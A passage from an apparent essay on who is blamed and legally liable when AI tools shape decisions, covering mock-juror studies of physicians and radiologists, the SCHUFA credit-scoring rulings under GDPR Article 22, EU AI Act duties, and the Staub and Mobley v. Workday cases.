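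About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. There are at least two reasonable ways to reassign that 15%:

- The deployer takes all of it, as an employer usually answers for an employee. The shares become 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user.
- Everyone's share grows in proportion. Dividing each by 0.85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%.

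This participant did neither and chose 25%, 30% and 45%. The deployer's share of the fault fell, and the victim's more than doubled.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". By the first standard, which counts any case where the deployer doesn't absorb the AI's whole share of the blame, it happened in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. By the second, which counts only shifts beyond a proportional increase, it happened in 26 of 95. The second figure is safer to cite, because Nguyen and colleagues don't insist that the deployer should always absorb the whole share.

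None of the four accidents involved a formal decision, but the person using the AI was in roughly the same position as someone who signs one. If the leakage also occurs in formal decisions, saying that the summariser is partly to blame could hurt the caseworker, because some people would later shift the software's share of the blame to the person who used it. It could even hurt the claimant, if jurors began to ask why she hadn't phoned to check that the agency had read the letter. Someone who wants the agency or the software company held responsible for the omission should name them from the start.

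### Physicians who reject an AI's advice

Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice. Courts have traditionally judged a doctor's treatment against standard care, so a doctor who gave an unusual treatment because an AI recommended it would seem to be taking a legal risk.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted with 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

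In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians took the role of medical experts because German courts appoint such experts and often follow their opinion, whereas American courts commonly leave the decision to lay jurors.

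| What the doctor gave, and what the AI had advised | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

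Participants in all four groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. In the later study, doctors who accepted an unusual recommendation and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings, so giving standard care against the AI's advice offered little protection. Doctors who gave the standard dose were rated higher when the AI had agreed with them. Among Americans, the difference was 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023.

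That drop might mean Americans have become less impressed by AI, or it might come from differences between the two studies, which recruited people through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently. Even the worst-rated doctor in the later study scored above the midpoint of the scale. The ratings show which choices look more reasonable, but they can't be used to estimate how many of these doctors would lose a lawsuit.

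The design also disadvantages the doctors who rejected advice. Every patient came to harm, so, as Tobia and colleagues point out, these doctors had rejected what turned out to be the better option. Participants knew this when they rated the decision, but the doctor couldn't have known it when choosing the dose. Real malpractice cases have the same bias, since a patient who recovers after her doctor overrules a bad recommendation has no reason to sue.

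Radiology experiments have tested judgments of liability more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

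Some participants also learned how often the AI wrongly calls a scan clear. This lowered the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect" until they see its error rate.

Jurors' judgments also depended on when the radiologist looked at the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed bleed, again with an AI that had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked only once, after the AI flagged the scan, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after.

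The second look changed nothing for the patient, so the jurors were apparently crediting the doctor for making an effort, or for forming a judgement without the AI. Anna, the insurance doctor who signed 50 denials without opening a file, did neither. But these experiments concern doctors treating patients, and none asked jurors to weigh a doctor's conduct against that of a company that set the doctor's workload.

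### Does the blame push doctors to follow the AI?

The Brown figures imply an incentive to do so. Suppose a radiologist overrides 1,000 AI warnings that she thinks are false alarms, and 20 of them turn out to be real bleeds. If all 20 patients sued, and juries decided in the same proportions as the participants, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with about 11 if she had missed the same bleeds with no AI involved. She could avoid nearly all of this risk by ordering another scan whenever the AI raised an alarm, but 980 patients would then have a scan they didn't need.

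The incentive is weaker for scans the AI calls clear. If she and the AI both missed 20 bleeds, she would lose about ten cases, or about seven if the jurors heard the AI's error rate. She would therefore face less liability for failing to catch the AI's omissions than for overruling its warnings, although catching omissions is one of the main reasons to have a radiologist read the scan.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, believes radiologists feel this pressure. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the tool. Three of the 20 clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* had similar concerns, while two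 thought AI could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a treatment. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

However, physicians who worry about disagreeing with an AI do not necessarily defer to it, and the worry may fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* followed the introduction of a tool that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the tool at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which were not available to the software. British radiologists also work under a different legal system from American ones, which may have made overriding the tool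 easier.

Doctors may also follow AI for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) feared that they and their colleagues would default to the AI's decisions because hospitals are so busy. To prevent this, a hospital would have to give doctors more time, and changing the liability rules would do little.

A small randomised trial tested whether telling physicians who is responsible changes how they diagnose. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning, and could change their own if the two differed. Before starting, three of the four groups each read a different statement about how responsibility was divided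 between physicians and the AI's developers.

Physicians who read that they were fully responsible got 60% of the final diagnoses right, about the same as the control group's 59%. Those who read that responsibility was shared equally got 50% right, though the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. Their confidence was also a much worse guide to their accuracy. Physicians in the "dynamic" group, who were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, did best, with 72% right.

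The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Their initial diagnoses had also been about equally accurate, so the dynamic group must have been better at telling which advice to accept. A prompt at the moment of disagreement may have helped simply by making people stop and check, in which case a message that never mentioned responsibility might work just as well. The result also needs repeating, because each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so the trial can't show that the equal group did worse because they felt less responsible.

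The trial is some evidence against the idea that any increase in responsibility makes doctors defer. The fully responsible physicians changed their minds less often than those in the equal and dynamic groups. The juror experiments found that jurors judge doctors more harshly for rejecting correct advice than for accepting wrong advice, but nobody told the physicians in the trial to expect this from a court. To learn whether this asymmetry affects treatment, researchers would have to vary the penalty for rejecting advice and observe what doctors do.

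Until someone does, the pressure probably has some effect when deferring has little downside for the doctor, as with an extra scan, and less when the doctor is confident that the advice would hurt the patient. Tobia and colleagues note that the risk of liability depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm, as well as on what a jury would think afterwards. A doctor who expects the AI's dose to injure someone can't avoid that risk by accepting it. If she gave the dose anyway to protect herself in court, she would be to blame for the injury, and her fear of a lawsuit would be a weak excuse.

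Hospitals can reduce the pressure themselves by having radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's, and by measuring the AI's error rate so that it can be presented in court. An early opinion may help the doctor's defence more than it helps the patient, though, since answering first didn't protect participants in the heart-sound experiment from a failing system.

### What a test of hidden omissions would need

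Across the experiments, people held a human responsible when that person visibly had a decision to make. An AI's involvement can lower the human's rating, as it did in the court case, but it seldom removes responsibility altogether.

None of these experiments varies hidden selection on its own. The drone overseers could see which actions were unavailable. The court experiment changed the reviewer's authority along with the software. In the studies of advice, the decision-makers knew what the adviser or the AI had recommended, even if they didn't know whether it was right. So the experiments provide little evidence about how people would judge the benefits caseworker, who didn't know there was a letter to look for.

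A direct test would keep the caseworker's authority, the ten minutes and the harm to the claimant the same in every version. In one version, the summary would mention the specialist's letter, and the caseworker would approve the cut anyway. In a second, the software would leave the letter out with no sign that anything was missing. In a third, the software would leave it out but warn the caseworker that summaries sometimes miss letters. Participants would rate the caseworker, the agency and the software company separately, answering different questions about blame, duty and who should pay.

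If people blamed the caseworker as much for a letter nobody could see as for one on the page, they would be ignoring the knowledge condition, which would be strong evidence for moral crumple zones. If they blamed the caseworker less but didn't blame the agency or the company more, they would be excusing the caseworker without holding anyone else responsible for the missing letter, which would be a different problem for the claimant.

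## Credit scores in European law: the SCHUFA ruling

In its best-known ruling on automated decisions, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide which of two companies had made one. This was a narrower task than that of the mock jurors, who had to decide whom to blame.

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and gives lenders the result as a score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information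 and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

The lender was the deployer, and any employee who approved the refusal was the signer. SCHUFA was the designer, but it also ran the software and sent out only the result.

### Two companies and no explanation

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

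Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved." These rules apply whether or not the automated processing counts as AI.

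If only the lender had made a decision about OQ, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its weights to her, because that duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision. The lender might have had to explain them but could not have done so, since lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The lender might also have said that an employee approved the refusal, so its decision wasn't solely automated. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site Netzpolitik, Hubrig (2026) calls this "organised irresponsibility", in which the bank sends people to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sends them back.

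OQ faced a gap in answerability. Perhaps nobody had done anything blameworthy, but SCHUFA knew why her score was low and, on this reading of the law, didn't have to tell her.

### The score as a decision

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Software produced that result automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low.

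The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. A German statute might have authorised the scoring, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts that the statute did.

The ruling limits a company's ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the decision. The CJEU applied the article to the score itself, so an employee's later approval of a refusal makes no difference if it relies heavily on the score. If the court had considered only the lender's decision, even a cursory approval might have taken the refusal outside Article 22.

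### What it means to draw strongly on a score

The judgment also uses the phrase "plays a determining role", but defines neither phrase. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them with scores below its cut-off. It refuses 97 of those 100, so an applicant with a low score has a 97% chance of refusal. Of the other 900, it accepts 600 and refuses 300 for reasons such as low income. The score and the decision therefore match in only 697 of the 1,000 cases, or about 70%, which makes the loan officers look fairly independent. The CJEU relied on the refusal rate among applicants with low scores, which is the more useful figure for somebody in OQ's position.

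A refusal rate of 97% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores often have other problems that a bank would notice. The bank could check by removing the score from the same 100 files and giving them to equally strict loan officers. If those officers refused 35, the score would account for at least 62 of the 97 refusals. If they refused 95, the score would have changed few results.

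Even in the second case, the original loan officers might have looked only at the score. They would then have relied on it completely, even though a proper review would usually have led to the same decision. The words "draws strongly" seem to fit this situation, since they describe how the lender decided and not what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence of such reliance would be a written rule to refuse everyone below the cut-off. Without such a rule, the bank's records might show how long officers spent on each file and whether they opened the applicant's payslips.

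### Who has to prove it

An applicant has access to none of this evidence, and German courts disagreed about who must prove that a score was decisive. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth held that if a lender pays for an agency's services, courts should presume that the score decisively influenced the lender's decision unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Three months later, Munich's higher regional court held that people who want to stop SCHUFA-style scoring must show concretely that a decision in their own case depended decisively on the score (OLG München, 2025). Another German decision, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), likewise held that a mere possibility of influence was not enough.

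Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the issue on 21 October 2026. Hubrig calls its approach a "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, courts presume that the score triggered the refusal, so the applicant no longer needs the bank's internal memos to prove this.

The fact that a score came before a refusal is weak evidence that the score led to it. A bank that requests a score for every application will have one on file before every refusal, even when the applicant has no income and no bank would have lent to them. The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who must produce the evidence. The bank knows its own lending policy, and SCHUFA can ask the bank, its customer, for that policy far more easily than a rejected applicant can.

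### How much the scorer must explain

A second CJEU ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what a scorer has to disclose. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

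The CJEU held that such a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, but it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. So a scorer can no longer refuse a request simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

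An explanation of this kind might tell Rosa that she would have ranked eighth without her career break. She could demand one under these rules only if Susan drew on the ranking strongly enough for the ranking itself to count as an automated decision.

The German ruling of October 2026 limits when people can ask how their credit score was calculated. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal more about its weighting. The Federal Court of Justice overturned those judgments, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must hear the four cases again. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA doesn't have to give the additional information for now. Hubrig explains that people can demand a detailed account of the calculation only once a score has put them at a disadvantage, for instance because a loan fell through. Hubrig objects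 that this reduces a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

That criticism is fair for somebody who wants to know before applying for a mortgage whether the calculation scores them oddly. They can still see their data and have mistakes corrected, because those rights don't depend on Article 22. Doing so would reveal a debt that SCHUFA had recorded wrongly, but not a weight that lowered people's scores for moving house.

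### Software that selects facts and gives no score

In its holding, the CJEU referred to "a probability value", but the summary that misled the benefits caseworker contained none. It is therefore unclear whether Article 22 would apply if a European agency used the same software.

Several points favour applying the ruling to AI summaries. Article 22 covers all automated processing, and scoring people is only one kind. The CJEU mainly worried that the company with the information would avoid explaining its work by calling it preparatory, and a company that makes summaries could do the same. The caseworker also clearly relied on the summary, having read almost nothing else, whereas a bank can compare a score with an applicant's income.

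But a summary, unlike a low score, may not point towards a particular result. Nobody can say that two-page summaries lead to a cut in almost all cases, so the kind of evidence that persuaded the CJEU doesn't exist. Treating every selection of facts as a decision would also risk making the ban far too wide, since it might then cover searching a case file for the word "hospital".

The two companies also have different legal positions. SCHUFA collects data for its own business, and the GDPR makes it responsible for what it does with them. A company that summarises an agency's files usually works on the agency's instructions, which leaves the agency with the main responsibility. The agency then can't refer the claimant elsewhere for an explanation, but it can say that a human decided. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human involvement must be more than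 token and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Signing 50 unread denials in ten seconds would fail that standard, but the benefits caseworker, who spent ten minutes on the case and could have refused the cut, might well meet it.

Article 22 could therefore protect people against a low score but not against a missing letter. That would be a pity, because the CJEU's rules on explanation, which require a company to let people understand which of their data it used, would help here. The caseworker didn't know the specialist's letter existed, but the claimant probably did, and she could have noticed that it wasn't among the data used.

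### A duty that depends on influence, not fault

The CJEU made SCHUFA answerable for its scores without finding that it had behaved badly. If banks follow the scores of an agency that tests them carefully and ignore those of an agency that never checks them, only the careful agency is making automated decisions. It has a duty to explain because it influences the banks' decisions and has the information. The ruling did not address compensation, which may depend on other rules, such as product liability law.

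The ruling doesn't excuse the lender. The CJEU left open whether the lender had made an automated decision of its own, and a bank that refuses a loan without looking at the applicant's circumstances is still to blame. A loan officer who told an applicant that SCHUFA had decided would be misusing the judgment.

A scorer could object that it can't know how each customer uses its scores, so it might not know whether it is making an automated decision. If one bank refuses everybody below a cut-off and another glances at the score after interviewing the applicant, the same calculation would be an automated decision for the first bank but not for the second. An appellant before Austria's highest administrative court raised a similar complaint, asking whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" have contributed to an automated decision. In June the court, VwGH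 (2026), restated the CJEU's test, under which the profiling must decisively guide the other company's conduct.

The objection has some force against punishment. Breaking Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It would be unfair to fine a scorer because a bank had lied about its lending policy. Victor, who designed the bail policy, is in a weaker position to object than SCHUFA, because his software predicted what judges would do with the score, while SCHUFA's score predicts only what borrowers will do.

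It has much less force against a duty to explain. SCHUFA knows how it calculated OQ's score, whatever the bank did with it. It can also require customers, as a condition of sale, to report whether they use a cut-off, and it can check a sample of their refusals. Now that the Wiesbaden court has found that banks nearly always refuse applicants with low scores, SCHUFA can hardly say that it doesn't know how banks use its scores. If it now told applicants only that the bank decides, this would be close to agency laundering, because the statement, though true, would hide SCHUFA's part in the refusal.

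German law now makes the scorer's knowledge a little less important. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. Six days later the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, explained in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section creates an exception to the ban in Article 22 but doesn't by itself entitle anyone to process personal data. It also advised companies that justify scoring by their legitimate interests to take account of the reasoning behind the section's lists of criteria, whether or not the score feeds into an automated decision. A scorer following this advice would apply the same standards to the bank that uses a cut-off and the bank that interviews applicants.

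Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left the change out.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and those duties apply without proof of reliance. The "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, is roughly the designer, and "deployer" has much its usual meaning. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include AI for hiring, deciding who gets public benefits and assessing credit.

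Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

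Under Article 26, deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A quota of 45 files a day would be hard to reconcile with "necessary support" if regulators take that to include time, though the article sets no minimum amount of time.

This division is sensible, since the provider can test the software and only the deployer can change the workload. The duty about automation bias seems less useful, because a general reminder not to trust the summary too much would help no more than the note on every VA sheet. A provider would help more by telling the agency that its software often drops free-form letters.

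The summariser might escape these duties. Article 6 of the AI Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and a provider could argue that shortening a file is such a task. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as preparatory, and the Act also denies the exemption to such scoring, since a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a summariser that selects pages without evaluating the person.

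If SCHUFA runs an AI system itself and sends a bank only a credit score, SCHUFA may be both the system's provider and its deployer. The bank could then argue that it isn't using the system, and that Article 26 therefore doesn't cover the training or workload of the loan officer who signs the refusal.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but in July the EU postponed them. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses.

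The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, as does a staff training duty that the July regulation weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and a short online course might be enough.

Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A European benefits agency that introduced a high-risk summariser today and left it largely unchanged could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, but only to decisions that courts treat as automated.

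## The biased subordinate and the hiring vendor in American law

In the SCHUFA case, one company's software shaped another company's decision. American courts had already faced a human version of this problem in employment law, when an unbiased manager dismissed someone because of what biased supervisors had told her.

Vincent Staub, a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois, served in the Army Reserve one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. According to Casebriefs' *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, his supervisor, Janice Mulally, gave him extra shifts without notice so that he would "pay back the department" for covering his absences. Mulally's supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, was also hostile to Staub's military duties.

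In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area. He said the rule she cited did not exist. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub denied this. Buck read his personnel file and fired him. Staub then complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning because of his military service. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, Buck never asked Mulally about this accusation. She talked to another personnel officer and stood by her decision.

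Buck was the signer, and nobody accused her of disliking reservists. But two people who did had chosen part of what she read.

### The cat's paw rule

Staub sued the hospital under a federal law that protects members of the armed forces from discrimination at work. A jury awarded him $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' word. The court called the suit a "cat's paw" case, after a fable. In the version in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat gets burned while the monkey gets the chestnuts.

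All eight justices who took part in the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) sided with Staub. Under the rule they laid down, the employer is liable if:

1. A supervisor does something out of hostility to the employee's military service.
2. The supervisor intends it to lead to a dismissal or some other penalty at work.
3. It is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning that the connection between them is not too remote or accidental.

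The hospital argued that Buck's own judgement broke the causal connection between the supervisors' acts and the firing, much as Victor might say that Ruth's judgement separates his bail policy from Omar's detention. The Supreme Court replied that a decision can have more than one proximate cause. Buck's decision would have displaced the supervisors' acts as a cause only if it had an independent origin and they could not have foreseen it. Someone who writes up an employee to get him fired can foresee that a manager will act on it, because that is what he hopes for.

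The hospital also wanted a "hard-and-fast rule", as quoted in Ogletree Deakins' *Decisionmaker’s Lack Of Discriminatory Motive Is Not Essential*, that a manager's independent investigation cancels out any earlier bias. The Supreme Court refused, partly because an employer could then protect itself just by having a personnel officer look through the file before each dismissal. If the investigation finds unrelated reasons that fully justify the dismissal, the employer is not liable. But Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test* explains that the biased report can remain a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it. Justice Samuel Alito would have given more protection to employers who investigate, according to Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet*.

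The majority was right to refuse. Buck reviewed the file, but Mulally's warning was in it, and she could not have learned that the warning was false by reading the file more carefully. She might have found out by calling Mulally and a few of Staub's colleagues.

### A program has no grudge

The causal part of the rule applies easily to software. A recruiter who checks a ranking against profiles written by the same software is in Buck's position, because the check depends on the source it is meant to test.

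The requirement of intent is harder to meet. A court would have to find a person who was hostile to reservists, since a program isn't. Suppose an AI system had summarised Staub's file for Buck and included Mulally's warning. The rule should apply as before, since the software would only have passed on her accusation. But suppose the hospital trained a system on ten years of written warnings, including Mulally's, and it now gives low scores to a reservist named Paul, whom she never met. Her hostility contributed to Paul's score, but the rule as worded doesn't cover him because she didn't intend to get him dismissed.

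Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a ban on intentional discrimination will miss much of the harm from this kind of inherited bias.

Their preferred legal tool, with reservations, was disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. A claimant has to identify a practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 equally qualified people over 40 apply for jobs. Software rates 300 of the younger group "strong" but only 180 of the older group. The recruiters interview half of those rated strong and 5% of everyone else, which comes to 185 younger applicants and 131 older ones. The recruiters treat people with the same rating alike, so all of the difference comes from the ratings.

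The employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business in race and sex cases, or that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age in age cases. Barocas and Selbst worried that software would pass such tests too easily, because it is designed to find features that predict what the employer counts as success. If past managers gave older staff unfairly low reviews, a model that predicts those reviews accurately may look well justified.

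Disparate impact law also covers only protected traits. The applicant whom the software ranked lower because she took time off to care for her father would need to show, for instance, that marking down career breaks disadvantages women.

Federal agencies have retreated from this approach. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that an April 2025 executive order required them to give such cases low priority. The order doesn't stop private individuals from suing, and the best-known American case on hiring software is a private suit.

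### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose platform employers use to collect and screen applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

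In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday's main defence is that employers decide whom to reject. It also told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still have a disparate impact, because a résumé can reveal age and race indirectly. Mobley's lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men.

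Workday's defence raises a legal problem because the federal laws mainly regulate employers. But they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was its customers' agent. His first complaint failed in January 2024 because it did not contain enough to support that argument. He tried again, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the agency theory go forward.

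In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. The plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this by letting its software reject applicants or recommend whom to advance. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools alledgedly differ from the spreadsheet because they do more than apply the employer's criteria.

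Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people. She discussed an older case in which the court held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. If the law exempted software, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the vendor can't be liable as an agent, it appears that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

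The vendor is plainly to blame morally, so this gap is only in legal liability. *Staub* also suggests that the employer might not escape liability, because Buck's innocence did not protect the hospital. But Mulally and Korenchuk were the hospital's own supervisors, so a court would have to extend the cat's paw rule to an outside company.

Lin rejected several of Mobley's other claims. She ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency", because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, though he may seek to revive them if evidence of intent emerges. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but under the precedents that bind Lin's court, awareness of such effects does not amount to intent.

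Moral blame has a lower threshold, since a company that knowingly sells an unfair ranking is reckless even if it would be happy for older applicants to get the jobs.

### Fifteen thousand applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This phrase refers to applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending that they be hired, and whose result was either sent to the employer or led the software to reject them automatically.

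Workday said it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject anybody by itself.

She also held that the applicants could proceed together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the results. The harm they allege is having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even if a recruiter sometimes ignores the rating. SCHUFA's duties, by contrast, depend on how heavily lenders rely on its score. The American approach suits curated decisions better in this respect, since an applicant seldom knows what a recruiter paid attention to. But an applicant seeking damages may still have to show what they lost because of the rating.

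The order did not find that Workday had discriminated. Its only legal consequence was that the court would send notices to possible members. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for certification at this stage as a "low bar". Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. More than 15,000 people have joined the suit.

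### Legal rulings and unproven facts

Since then, Lin has ruled on several legal questions, mostly against Workday. On 6 March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse her after a final judgment, which would end the age claim regardless of the evidence.

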